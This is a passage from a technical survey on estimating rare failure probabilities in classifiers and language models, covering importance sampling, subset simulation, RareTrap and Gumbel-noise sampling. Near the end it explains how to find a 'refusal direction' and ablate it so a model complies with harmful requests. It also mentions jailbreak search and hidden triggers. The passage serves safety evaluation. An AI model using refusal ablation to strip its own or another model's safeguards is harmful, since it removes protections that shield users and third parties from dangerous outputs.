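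The choice of thresholds can also cause errors. In theory the product formula holds for any intermediate thresholds, but Webb and colleagues found that, with imperfect random walks, keeping a quarter or half of the images at each level instead of a tenth biased the estimates. *SCARCE* (2026), by Wang, Dong and colleagues, found a larger error on MNIST, where conventional subset simulation gave an average failure probability of about 0.0096 and the reference value was 0.0040. They attribute this to a threshold so loose that the method declared failures too early and stopped. Their method sets its thresholds from data and came within about 0.00001 of the reference, but used about 50% more queries. Failures this common are easy to count, so the comparison is a good check on accuracy, but it gives little evidence of how the methods perform when the failure probability is one in a million.

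### Random prompts and one rare token

Prompts are harder to handle than images because they consist of discrete tokens, there is no obvious density over them, and replacing a single word can change the reply completely. Wu and Hilton avoid some of these problems by choosing a very simple distribution, in which each token is drawn independently, so the probability of a prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities. They used eight such distributions, with prompts of 21 to 34 tokens. One produces random hexadecimal strings, and another draws Spanish tokens according to their frequency. A failure occurs when a chosen token $t$ gets the highest logit.

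Two of their four methods use importance sampling, which means drawing prompts from a second distribution, the proposal $q$, under which failures are more common. Each failure then counts only as much as its importance weight, the ratio of its original probability to its probability under the proposal:

$$\Pr_{c \sim D}\big[h(f(c),c) = 1\big] = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim q}\left[\frac{D(c)}{q(c)}\, h(f(c),c)\right]$$

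A failing prompt that is 10,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $D$ counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as $q$ can produce every failing prompt that $D$ can, but finding a good $q$ is hard.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities. For each position $i$ and each possible token $v$, it uses the gradient of the target token's logit to estimate how much putting $v$ at position $i$ would raise that logit. Averaging this over many prompts gives a score $s_i(v)$, and the new token probabilities are

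$$q_i(v) \propto D_i(v)\, e^{s_i(v)/T}$$

where a lower $T$ favours high-scoring tokens more strongly. The definition is circular, because the average is over prompts drawn from $q$ itself. ITGIS therefore starts with the original distribution, draws a batch of 256 prompts, updates the scores and repeats this 256 times. The final estimate is the average of the weighted failure counts over all batches.

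The weakness of ITGIS is that it adds up the effects of separate tokens. If the target logit is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt are identical, no single token is responsible and ITGIS may not find the pattern. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole prompt instead. With $M_t(c)$ for the logit of the target token, its proposal is

$$q(c) \propto D(c)\, e^{M_t(c)/T}$$

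This distribution is too complicated to sample from directly, so MHIS takes a random walk over prompts. At each step it picks a position in the prompt, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal rule from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. MHIS must also estimate the constant that makes $q$ sum to one, but Wu and Hilton found that this estimate accounted for little of the error.

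### Extrapolating from ordinary prompts

Both importance samplers must find prompts that produce the target token. Wu and Hilton's other two methods, which they call activation extrapolation, use the model's internal values on ordinary prompts to estimate how often those values would become extreme enough to produce that token.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simpler of the two methods. For each prompt, it records the target token's logit minus the highest logit, and it treats this difference as normally distributed. If the difference averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, the target has the highest logit only when the difference reaches zero, five standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. The tested version uses a slightly different formula, with constants fitted to known probabilities. The estimate depends on the tail having the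 assumed shape, but the samples come almost entirely from the middle of the distribution.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption. The last layer of the network turns a vector of internal values, the activation, into the logits. QLD collects this vector for $n$ random prompts and rescales the vectors so that their components are uncorrelated. It then splits each one into a part $a$ along a chosen direction and a remainder $b$. QLD assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent, so it can pair the $a$ from one prompt with the $b$ from any other, and $n$ prompts yield $n^2$ synthetic activations. The estimate is the proportion of these that give the target token the highest logit. With 65,536 prompts there are about 4.3 billion combinations, but sorting lets the program count the ones that favor the target token without checking each combination.

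How much this helps depends on the direction. If the model outputs the target whenever $a$ alone is extreme, QLD is no better than direct sampling, because recombining the parts produces no larger value of $a$ than the original prompts. If both parts contribute equally, QLD needs only about $1/\sqrt{p}$ prompts to detect an event of probability $p$, or around 32,000 for one in a billion. Wu and Hilton chose the direction of the shortest rescaled activation vector that makes the model output the target.

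### Which estimates came closest

Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers. To obtain reference probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens per case with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, or all of them if there were fewer. Each method was limited to roughly $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls, so direct sampling would usually have found no instance of the target token. The reference probabilities are uncertain near $10^{-9}$, because a token that rare appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

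They scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by the Itakura–Saito loss, $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, which depends only on the ratio of the two. (This $q$ is not the proposal.) The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
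|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

On average, importance sampling did best, and GLD was hardly better than giving the same answer for every token. ITGIS did best on the smallest model but fell behind as the models grew, probably because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens. Losses varied a lot between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for one distribution and 2.30 for another. QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution.

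Even the best of these estimates are rough. An estimate 11 times too high, or 3.8 times too low, would receive a loss of 1.48. The losses also make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because Wu and Hilton first corrected the raw outputs with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of the other target tokens. Someone estimating the probability of a real failure wouldn't have those probabilities.

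Despite these results, Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation, partly because importance sampling fails if no one can find a bad input. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function whose output looks random. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, and a hidden trigger in a language model could be just as hard to find. But one can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

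Their other reason is that developers can adjust a model's parameters to make the estimate smaller, if it varies smoothly with those parameters. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training. QLD would let developers reduce the probability of a failure that no one has found.

This supports the approach more than QLD itself. With far more samples, QLD's loss fell, then levelled off above those of the importance samplers, so its main problem seems to be that $a$ and $b$ are not really independent. QLD also did worse on the larger models, and even those had only four layers.

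### From Gaussian noise to prompts

Splitting would be attractive for language models if we could move through prompts in small steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) provides a way to do this with RareTrap, a method that takes small steps among ordinary numbers and converts the numbers into prompts.

The conversion relies on a surrogate, a language model used only for its embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens. RareTrap draws a vector $z$ of 200 independent standard normal numbers. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, it calculates a point in the embedding space,

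$$e_\ell(z) = \mu + C^{1/2} Q R_\ell\, z$$

and picks the token whose embedding is nearest. Here $\mu$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings, $Q$ places the 200 numbers in the larger embedding space, and $R_\ell$ is a different rotation for each position. RareTrap draws $Q$ and the rotations at random once and then keeps them fixed. Each $z$ therefore produces exactly one prompt, $c(z)$, and the normal distribution of $z$ defines a distribution over prompts.

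The severity score is computed from the reply. For over-generation, it is the number of tokens, and for degenerate repetition, it measures how often short token sequences recur. With greedy decoding, the prompt determines the reply and therefore the score, so subset simulation can proceed much as it does for images, without access to the target model's weights or logits.

The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort illustrates the arithmetic. A reply counted as a failure if it was at least 20,000 tokens long.

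| Stage | New replies | Threshold for the next stage | Fraction reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 1,000 | 878 tokens | 0.1 |
| Replies of at least 878 tokens | 900 | 1,719 tokens | 0.1 |
| Replies of at least 1,719 tokens | 900 | 8,118 tokens | 0.1 |
| Replies of at least 8,118 tokens | 900 | 20,000 tokens | 0.335 |

Each later stage keeps the 100 most severe cases from the stage before and takes nine steps from each, producing 900 new replies. The total is $1{,}000 + 3 \times 900 = 3{,}700$ replies. Eshra and colleagues report a probability of $3.35 \times 10^{-4}$, which equals $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, so the final fraction must have been 0.335. Direct sampling with 3,700 prompts would produce 1.2 failures on average and would have a 29% chance of producing none.

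If the 1,000 cases at each stage were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, compared with 90% for direct sampling at the same cost. The real error is probably larger because RareTrap takes only one step per new case, so many cases will resemble the 100 they came from. Webb and colleagues took up to 2,000 steps per case, but RareTrap takes fewer to keep the method affordable for a commercial model.

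Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four configurations, with five runs of each. In all four, RareTrap's average estimate fell within the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they checked this way.

Tied scores are a known source of error. RareTrap multiplies by exactly 0.1 at every completed stage, but if 30% of the cases share the threshold score, the factor should be 0.3, and the estimate is a third of the correct value. Ties are common because neighbouring values of $z$ can produce the same prompt, and different prompts can produce replies of the same length. Webb and colleagues' algorithm avoids this error by counting the fraction that reaches each threshold. In one run with 100 numbers in $z$ instead of 200, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two consecutive stages, and Eshra and colleagues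 gave no estimate.

A larger issue is that changing the surrogate changes the distribution of prompts over which the probability is defined. Eshra and colleagues found that this could change an estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B, the probability of over-generation was 0.545 with the model as its own surrogate and 0.0093 with Qwen3-0.6B, a 59-fold difference. Neither figure is wrong, because they are probabilities over different distributions.

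Using the same surrogate for every model makes comparisons fairer, but the results still depend on which surrogate is used. The newer Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was 1.2 times as likely as Qwen3.8-27B to produce degenerate repetition when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B, and seven times as likely when it was Qwen2.5-0.5B. The prompts consist of 40 tokens chosen by their position in an embedding space, so they are nothing like ordinary requests. Phi-4-reasoning ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts tried with each surrogate, which would make it unusable if real prompts had the same effect. Eshra and colleagues describe their probabilities as controlled reference measures, not forecasts of how often users will see the behaviour.

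### When the decoding is random too

RareTrap used greedy decoding for open-weight models but the providers' default sampling for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. With sampling, the score depends on both the prompt and the random numbers $\omega$ used to generate the reply. We denote the severity of the reply by $r(c,\omega)$.

Subset simulation can still work, but on pairs $(z, \omega)$. Each step suggests a nearby $z'$, and querying the model automatically supplies a fresh $\omega'$. If the new reply reaches the threshold, the walk moves to the new pair, and otherwise it keeps the old prompt together with its old reply. This is a valid Metropolis–Hastings step for the combined distribution, provided that the program stores the old score and doesn't query the old prompt again. With $\tau$ for the failure threshold, the product of the fractions therefore estimates

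$$\Pr_{z,\omega}\big[r(c(z),\omega) \ge \tau\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(c(z))\big]$$

which is the joint failure rate for RareTrap's distribution of prompts. So the figure of 3.35 in 10,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is not an input failure probability. It could come from a model like A or one like B in the earlier example, and a tester could find out which by sending the prompts from the last stage again.

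Searching among prompts saves samples only to the extent that the prompt determines severity. If severity depended only on the decoding, a prompt near one that had produced a long reply would be no more likely than any other to produce another. By the last stage, only about one in 1,000 new replies would reach the threshold, so about one of the 900 steps would succeed and nearly all the cases would be copies. The thresholds would still rise, because the algorithm would keep selecting the longest replies it already had, but the estimate would be little better than a direct count.

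The estimate covers the provider's safety filter as well as the model. The filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. That share fell to about 30% by the fourth stage as the search moved towards prompts that passed the filter.

### Voting away the randomness

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, test models on school mathematics problems made from templates with random names and numbers. For each problem, the model generates $K$ answers and a majority vote decides the final one. Both the problems and the decoding are also random here, but the vote suppresses most of the randomness from decoding. They estimate the probability that the vote is wrong, averaged over problems.

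Voting makes the result depend mainly on the problem. Suppose that all the wrong answers to a problem are the same and that ties count as failures, as they do in this study. A vote among 16 answers is then wrong less than 1% of the time if each answer is wrong 20% of the time, and almost always wrong if each is wrong 80% of the time. Most problems therefore have a failure probability near 0 or 1, as they would under greedy decoding.

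The remaining failures tend to share a cause. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures at low reasoning effort involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues exploit this with the cross-entropy method, which learns a proposal distribution for importance sampling. The method starts by filling each blank in the template uniformly at random. After each round, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures, and after ten rounds it uses the resulting distribution as the proposal. The proposal also mixes in a share of the original distribution to limit the importance weights. If that share is 10%, for example, no weight exceeds 10.

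The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with 16 votes. With four votes, the saving on the same template was only 6%, which is consistent with the search learning little from random decoding errors. For every other combination of model and template, the saving was below 20-fold. The method distinguished models that would look equally good on an ordinary test. On one template with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%.

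To save money, Kim and colleagues drew the votes from a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per problem. They took their reference probabilities from the same pool, so the comparison tests the sampling method but not whether the pool represents the model accurately.

The method also learns only from complete failures. It has no severity score to guide it towards failures it hasn't yet sampled, so it samples uniformly until it finds one. It can make the estimate for a known kind of failure much more precise, but it is less useful for finding failures too rare to appear in the first few rounds. Webb and colleagues had rejected the cross-entropy method for images because importance sampling works poorly in high dimensions, which is much less of a problem for a template with five blanks.

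*Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in Language Models* (Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) is also about importance sampling. Eshra and colleagues group it with Wu and Hilton's work as a study of random inputs.

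## What changes when the randomness lies in the output

In the last section, the tester chose the distribution of inputs, whether pixel noise or random strings of tokens. With a fixed prompt, the distribution is over outputs, and the target model determines it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They describe Wu and Hilton's problem as involving random inputs to a deterministic predictor, whereas they hold the input fixed and study the different paths the output can take.

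### What the tester has to work with

The table compares a noisy image given to a classifier with a sampled reply to a fixed prompt.

| Feature | Noisy image | Sampled reply |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the distribution | The tester | The target model and its decoding settings |
| Probability of one outcome | A density formula chosen by the tester | The product of the token probabilities |
| Entry of the randomness | All at once | One token at a time, each depending on the earlier ones |
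| Effect of a small change | Usually a small change in the score | Possibly a different reply from that point on |
| Guidance before any failure | The classifier's margin and its gradient | Often nothing until the judge reads the finished reply |
| Restarting halfway | No natural halfway point | Possible from any prefix |

A tester with access to the token probabilities can calculate the exact probability of any completion by running the model once over the finished text. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) start from this probability in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which applies sampling methods from statistical physics to language models.

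This doesn't give $\pi(c)$, because even a narrow failure covers too many completions to add up their probabilities. Yang and colleagues count about $10^{47}$ possible 10-token outputs for GPT-2 Small, of which about $2 \times 10^{43}$ contain any given token. The problem is worse for longer replies. If a tester found a billion different failing replies, each with a probability of $10^{-44}$, together they would contribute only $10^{-35}$ to $\pi(c)$.

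When the randomness lies in the input, a tester can often create small moves even though prompts are discrete. RareTrap does this by converting ordinary numbers into prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to the model's internal activations, which are continuous. The random walk then follows a distribution fitted to the activations, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well that distribution matches the real one.

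Small edits are more awkward to make in a completion than in a prompt. Wu and Hilton's random prompts consist of independent tokens, so replacing one leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged. In a completion, each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. If "cannot" is changed to "can" in the reply "I cannot help with that, because it is illegal", the rest of the sentence becomes very improbable. A more natural edit is to cut the completion at some token and have the model generate a new ending, as Dorman and colleagues do.

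The judge is another obstacle because it often can't classify a reply until the reply is complete. A reply that opens with dangerous instructions may be quoting them as a warning. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent, a model that acts through software tools, whose combination of actions deletes important data. We can tell afterwards whether the data are gone, but no natural score measures how close an unfinished run is to deleting them. Splitting needs intermediate thresholds, which a score that is always 0 or 1 doesn't provide. Dorman and colleagues say such cases need a smoothly varying proxy that correlates well with the failure.

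The length of the reply also matters when the tester samples from a proposal, because the importance weight of a completion is a product of one ratio per generated token. Yang and colleagues point out that a long prompt adds no factors to this product. If the target model's probability is 1.1 times the proposal's at each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 190 million.

### A sampler with its noise written out

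One could argue that the table describes the same problem in two ways, because a fixed prompt with random seeds is itself a random-input problem. The Gumbel-max trick, a standard way of sampling from a list of probabilities, makes this argument precise.

A Gumbel random number is $-\ln(-\ln U)$, where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1. At step $t$, the sampler draws an independent Gumbel number $u_t(v)$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's logit and picks the highest total:

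$$x_t = \arg\max_v \big[z_v(c, x_{<t}) + u_t(v)\big]$$

This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. To see why, suppose that token $v$ has total $y$. The chance that another token $w$ has a lower total is $\exp(-e^{z_w - y})$. Multiplying these chances together, and then by the density of $v$'s own total, gives an integral over $y$:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{z_v - y} \exp\Big(-e^{-y}\sum_w e^{z_w}\Big)\,dy = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

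Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, apply the trick at every step, which puts all the randomness of the text into the noise. Write $u$ for the whole collection of noise values and $F(c,u)$ for the completion they produce. Then

$$\pi(c) = \Pr_u\big[h(F(c,u),c) = 1\big]$$

which has the same form as an input failure probability. The noise even resembles pixel noise, since its components are independent and have a known density, although a 200-token reply from GPT-2 uses about 10 million of them. Top-k and top-p sampling fit the same formula, because they only alter the logits before the sampler adds the noise. A program can also store the noise and use it again. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does this to generate altered versions of students' writing from the same random draws.

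The mathematics of direct sampling is the same whether the randomness lies in the input or the output. The method needs only independent draws and a way to judge whether each one is the rare event, so it works equally well for images, prompts and noise. The source of the randomness matters when a method searches for the rare event.

### Nearby noise and distant replies

Suppose the first token of a reply can only be a refusal, with probability 0.999, or an agreement, with probability 0.001. The refusal's logit is higher by $\ln 999$, or about 6.9, so the sampler picks the agreement only if the noise added to its logit exceeds the refusal's noise by more than 6.9. Increasing that difference in noise from 1 to 6.8 has no effect on the output, but increasing it from 6.8 to 7.0 changes the refusal to an agreement.

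After that flip, the model reads a different prefix and computes different logits at every later step, so even unchanged noise can produce a completely different text. The severity score is constant within regions of the noise space and jumps between them. Its gradient with respect to the noise is therefore zero almost everywhere, and you can't tell from a refusal's score whether the noise was close to a jump.

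An experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues gives indirect evidence of how far such changes spread. They altered a model, kept the noise the same, and compared the texts before and after. Altering a model changes its logits, and adding a little to a token's logit affects the choice in the same way as adding it to the token's noise. One edit made GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. The edited model then continued the first five words of Wikipedia sentences, most of which had nothing to do with the Louvre. Its continuations still differed from the original model's by 10% to 15% in normalised edit distance, even though this was among the most precise alterations they tried. With an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, the weightlifter in one biography became a squash player. They attribute the drift to small differences in token choice that accumulate as the model generates text.

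*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) looked for single tokens that lead to very different text if sampled instead of an alternative. It analyzed GPT-3.5 on seven evaluation tasks and found sudden changes in many outputs. Some forking tokens were as innocuous as a space.

Roughness is a matter of degree, though. An edit distance of 10% to 15% means that much of the text stayed the same. RareTrap's landscape also has abrupt jumps, because its numbers can produce only whole tokens, but Eshra and colleagues found that its search reached progressively more severe replies. Splitting over the noise might work for a failure such as excessive length, if many small changes to the noise lengthen the reply a little.

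Closeness in noise also depends on how the program samples. Instead of using Gumbel noise, it could divide the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as wide as the token's probability, and choose the token whose interval contains a uniform random number. The completions would have the same distribution, but a small change in the number could switch the choice to whichever token happens to have the next interval.

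The two samplers also respond differently when the probabilities change. With Gumbel noise, a selected token will be selected again under the same noise if its odds against every other token improve, a property that *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) calls counterfactual stability. The uniform sampler lacks this property. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the number drawn is 0.35, which selects B. If the probabilities change to 0.4, 0.55 and 0.05, B's odds improve against both other tokens, but 0.35 now selects A. Using neighbouring integer seeds doesn't help either, because a good random number generator turns them into unrelated noise.

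The more important difference is that the noise has an order, which the formula $F(c,u)$ hides by presenting it as one long vector. The noise for the 50th token cannot affect the first 49, so a tester who finds a promising beginning can keep it and redraw only the later noise by asking the model to continue from that prefix again. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do this with many partly written replies at once, copying the promising ones and dropping some of the others. All the tokens come from the original model, and adjusted weights keep the estimate unbiased.

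### The ideal proposal

It would help to know which prefixes are promising. The best possible answer comes from asking what the perfect proposal for importance sampling would be. For completions, the estimate from $N$ draws is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i,c), \qquad x_i \sim q(\cdot \mid c)$$

As with prompts, the proposal must be able to produce every failing completion that the target model can. (Angell and colleagues require the proposal to cover harmless completions as well, but those contribute zero to the estimate anyway.) The variance of a single draw is

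$$\sum_x \frac{p(x \mid c)^2\, h(x,c)}{q(x \mid c)} - \pi(c)^2$$

where the sum runs over completions that $q$ can produce. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at least $\pi(c)^2$, and it equals $\pi(c)^2$ when $q$ is proportional to $p \cdot h$. Since the values of $p \cdot h$ add up to $\pi(c)$, the ideal proposal is

$$q^*(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\, h(x,c)}{\pi(c)}$$

The proposal $q^*$ is the target model's own distribution conditioned on failure. It gives harmless completions probability zero and makes each failing completion $1/\pi(c)$ times as likely as it is under $p$. Every failing completion therefore has the same importance weight, $p/q^* = \pi(c)$, so the estimate has zero variance and one sample is enough.

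However, the formula contains $\pi(c)$, the probability the tester is trying to estimate. The tester can draw from $q^*$ without knowing $\pi(c)$ by sampling from the target model until a reply fails and keeping that reply. But this takes $1/\pi(c)$ attempts on average, which is the sampling that importance sampling was supposed to avoid, and the tester still can't calculate the weight.

A language model writes one token at a time, so it is useful to express $q^*$ in the same way. Let $s$ be a prefix, $sv$ the same prefix followed by token $v$, and $V(s)$ the continuation failure probability, meaning the chance that the completion ends in failure if the target model finishes it from $s$. For a finished completion, $V$ is simply the judge's verdict, 0 or 1. For an unfinished one, it is an average over the next token:

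$$V(s) = \sum_v p(v \mid c, s)\, V(sv)$$

Under $q^*$, the probability that a completion begins with $s$ is the total probability of the failing completions that begin with $s$, divided by $\pi(c)$, which comes to $p(s \mid c)\,V(s)/\pi(c)$. Dividing this expression for $sv$ by the one for $s$ gives the rule for the next token:

$$q^*(v \mid c, s) = p(v \mid c, s)\,\frac{V(sv)}{V(s)}$$

Tokens that raise the chance of failure become more likely, and tokens that lower it become less likely. The recursion for $V$ ensures that the new probabilities sum to one. When we multiply these probabilities over a whole completion, each intermediate $V$ appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. This leaves $p(x \mid c)$ times the final verdict, divided by the value of $V$ before the first token, which is $\pi(c)$. The product is therefore $q^*(x \mid c)$ again.

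Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, derive the same rule for a wider class of problems and call $V$ the optimal twist function. Liu and colleagues call it the prefix value function. In theory, $V$ makes up for a judge that gives no useful signal on unfinished replies, because it scores each one by the probability that it will end in the failure.

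Calculating $V$ exactly is infeasible except in toy cases. Halfway through a 10-token output from GPT-2, about $3 \times 10^{23}$ continuations remain. Calculating $V$ for the empty prefix would also already give $\pi(c)$. Yang and colleagues note that training a second model to predict $V$ from ordinary replies is limited by the same scarcity of failures, since only about one reply in $1/\pi(c)$ is a failure.

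An approximation of $V$ can still be useful. Choosing the next token requires only the relative values of $V$ for the available tokens, so a score that is wrong by a constant factor gives the same proposal. If the relative values are wrong too, the importance weights correct for the error on average, but the estimate has some added variance. Some estimators learn an approximation of $V$, while others, such as the steered copies of the model that Angell and colleagues use, are meant to imitate $q^*$ without calculating $V$.

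### A refusal or an agreement

To illustrate with the two-token opening from the noise example, suppose the reply fails with probability 0.00001 after a refusal and 0.5 after an agreement.

| First token | Probability under the target model | $V$ after it | Contribution to $\pi(c)$ | Probability under $q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.999 | 0.00001 | 0.00000999 | 2% |
| Agreement | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 98% |

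The contributions add up to a $\pi(c)$ of about 0.00051. The ideal proposal starts with an agreement 98% of the time because 98% of all failures start with one.

It also changes the later tokens so that every reply ends in failure, which makes failing continuations twice as likely after an agreement and 100,000 times as likely after a refusal. Both kinds of reply then have the same weight, about 0.00051. This weight is the product of a factor for the first token and a factor for the rest of the reply. These are $0.001/0.98$ and 0.5 for an agreement, and about 51 and 0.00001 for a refusal.

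A tester who knows about the two branches doesn't need a special proposal. The model gives the exact probabilities of the first token, so the only unknowns are the two values of $V$. Starting the reply with the agreement and sampling 100 continuations estimates $V$ for the agreement with a relative error of 10%. Estimating $\pi(c)$ with the same precision by sampling whole replies would take about 196,000 samples. Ignoring the refusals would make the estimate only 2% too low. Real replies are harder because they can begin in many ways and the decisive choice may come much later, so the tester has to discover which prefixes matter.

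It might seem that a proposal could capture most of the benefit by copying the first step of $q^*$ and leaving the rest to the target model. Suppose it starts with an agreement 98% of the time and then continues normally. Yang and colleagues split the variance of an importance-sampling estimate into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi) = \frac{\pi^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

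Here $\pi$ is short for $\pi(c)$, and $r$ is the probability that a draw from the proposal fails. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how much the proposal's mix of failures differs from the target model's, and is zero if they match. For the 98% proposal, $r$ is 0.49 and the first part is about 1, compared with 1,960 for direct sampling. But the second part is about 1,920, so the variance is hardly lower than direct sampling's.

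Nearly all of this variance comes from the refusals that fail. They make up 2% of the target model's failures but less than one in a million of the proposal's failures, so each has a weight of about 50. A run of 1,000 draws contains about 20 refusals, but only one run in 5,000 includes a refusal that fails. Such a run gives an estimate of about 0.05, a hundred times too high. The other runs give about 0.0005, with a typical error of around 3%.

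If the later tokens have to stay as they are, the variance is lowest when the proposal starts with an agreement only 18% of the time, and it is then about 35 times lower than with direct sampling. Yet the typical error in a run of 1,000 draws is about 10%, so the 98% proposal does better in almost every run. Yang and colleagues compare estimators by how many orders of magnitude separate the estimate from the truth in 95% of repeated runs, because a limited number of test runs can miss the rare, large errors that dominate the variance. The 98% proposal does better by that measure, although the errors in its worst runs are far larger.

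## Importance sampling with a steered copy of the model

The ideal proposal is the target model's distribution conditioned on failure, but sampling from it takes too much compute. Angell and colleagues approximate it with an "unsafe" copy of the target model, altering the copy's internal activity so that it fails more often. They sample replies from the copy, judge them, and use importance weights to estimate how often the unaltered model would fail.

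### Why the weights correct for the copy

Write $w(x) = p(x \mid c)/q(x \mid c)$ for the importance weight of a completion. The estimate $\hat\pi$ is the average of $w(x)\,h(x,c)$ over $N$ completions drawn from the proposal. It is unbiased because every term has the right expectation:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[w(x)\,h(x,c)\big] &= \sum_{x:\,q(x \mid c) > 0} q(x \mid c)\,\frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}\,h(x,c) \\
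&= \sum_{x:\,q(x \mid c) > 0} p(x \mid c)\,h(x,c) = \pi(c)
\end{aligned}$$

The last step requires $q(x \mid c)$ to be positive for every failing completion that the target model can produce (the support condition). If the proposal can't produce some of them, the estimate converges to $\pi(c)$ minus their total probability under the target model.

A steered copy meets this condition because softmax gives every token a positive probability. Sampling from the copy with top-k or top-p can still violate the condition, because it removes tokens that the target model might use. If the operator truncates the target model's distribution, the tester should calculate $p$ from the truncated distribution, so that replies ruled out by the operator's settings get a weight of zero.

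The support condition is therefore easy to meet, but it is much harder to find a steered copy that fails often and in roughly the same ways as the target model.

### Building the unsafe copy

In a transformer, the usual kind of language model, each layer reads and updates a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Activation steering changes this vector while the model runs, without changing the model's weights. For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues look for a "refusal direction", following earlier work by Arditi and colleagues. They give the model 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, record the residual stream just before the reply begins, and average it within each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a candidate direction.

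Each combination of layer and token position gives a different candidate direction, and another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts are used to choose between them. Removing the chosen direction should make the model comply with harmful requests while hardly changing its predictions on harmless ones. Adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

If $a$ is the residual stream and $r$ the refusal direction, the steered copy uses

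$$\tilde a = a - \lambda\, r\,(r^\top a)$$

at every layer and token. At $\lambda = 0$ the copy is identical to the target model, and at $\lambda = 1$ it has lost the whole component along $r$.

Strong steering makes failures common, but they may be failures that the target model would hardly ever write. Angell and colleagues therefore bring the copy back towards the target in two ways. The first is to mix the two models' probabilities at every token. With $s$ for the text so far and $q_\lambda$ for the steered copy,

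$$q_{\text{mix}}(v \mid c, s) = (1-\alpha)\,q_\lambda(v \mid c, s) + \alpha\,p(v \mid c, s)$$

This keeps the ratio $p/q$ for each token at or below $1/\alpha$. But these limits multiply across tokens, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the weight of a 20-token reply could in principle reach $10^{20}$. Mixing whole samples, as Kim and colleagues did, limits the weights much more tightly. If the target model generated 10% of the replies from start to finish, and the tester used $0.1\,p(x \mid c) + 0.9\,q(x \mid c)$ as the denominator of every weight, no weight could exceed 10 and the variance could be at most about ten times that of direct sampling.

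The second way is to have the copy write the first $t$ tokens and the target model write the rest. Each later token's sampling probability equals its probability under the target model, so these tokens contribute a factor of 1 to the weight. This works well if the opening largely determines whether the reply fails.

That leaves the steering strength $\lambda$, the mixture $\alpha$ and the switch point $t$ to choose. Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which Kim and colleagues used to fill in the blanks of their mathematics problems. It looks for the proposal $q_\phi$ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the ideal proposal $q^*$. (KL divergence is the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities, and is zero only if they are identical.) Here $\phi$ stands for the three settings, and

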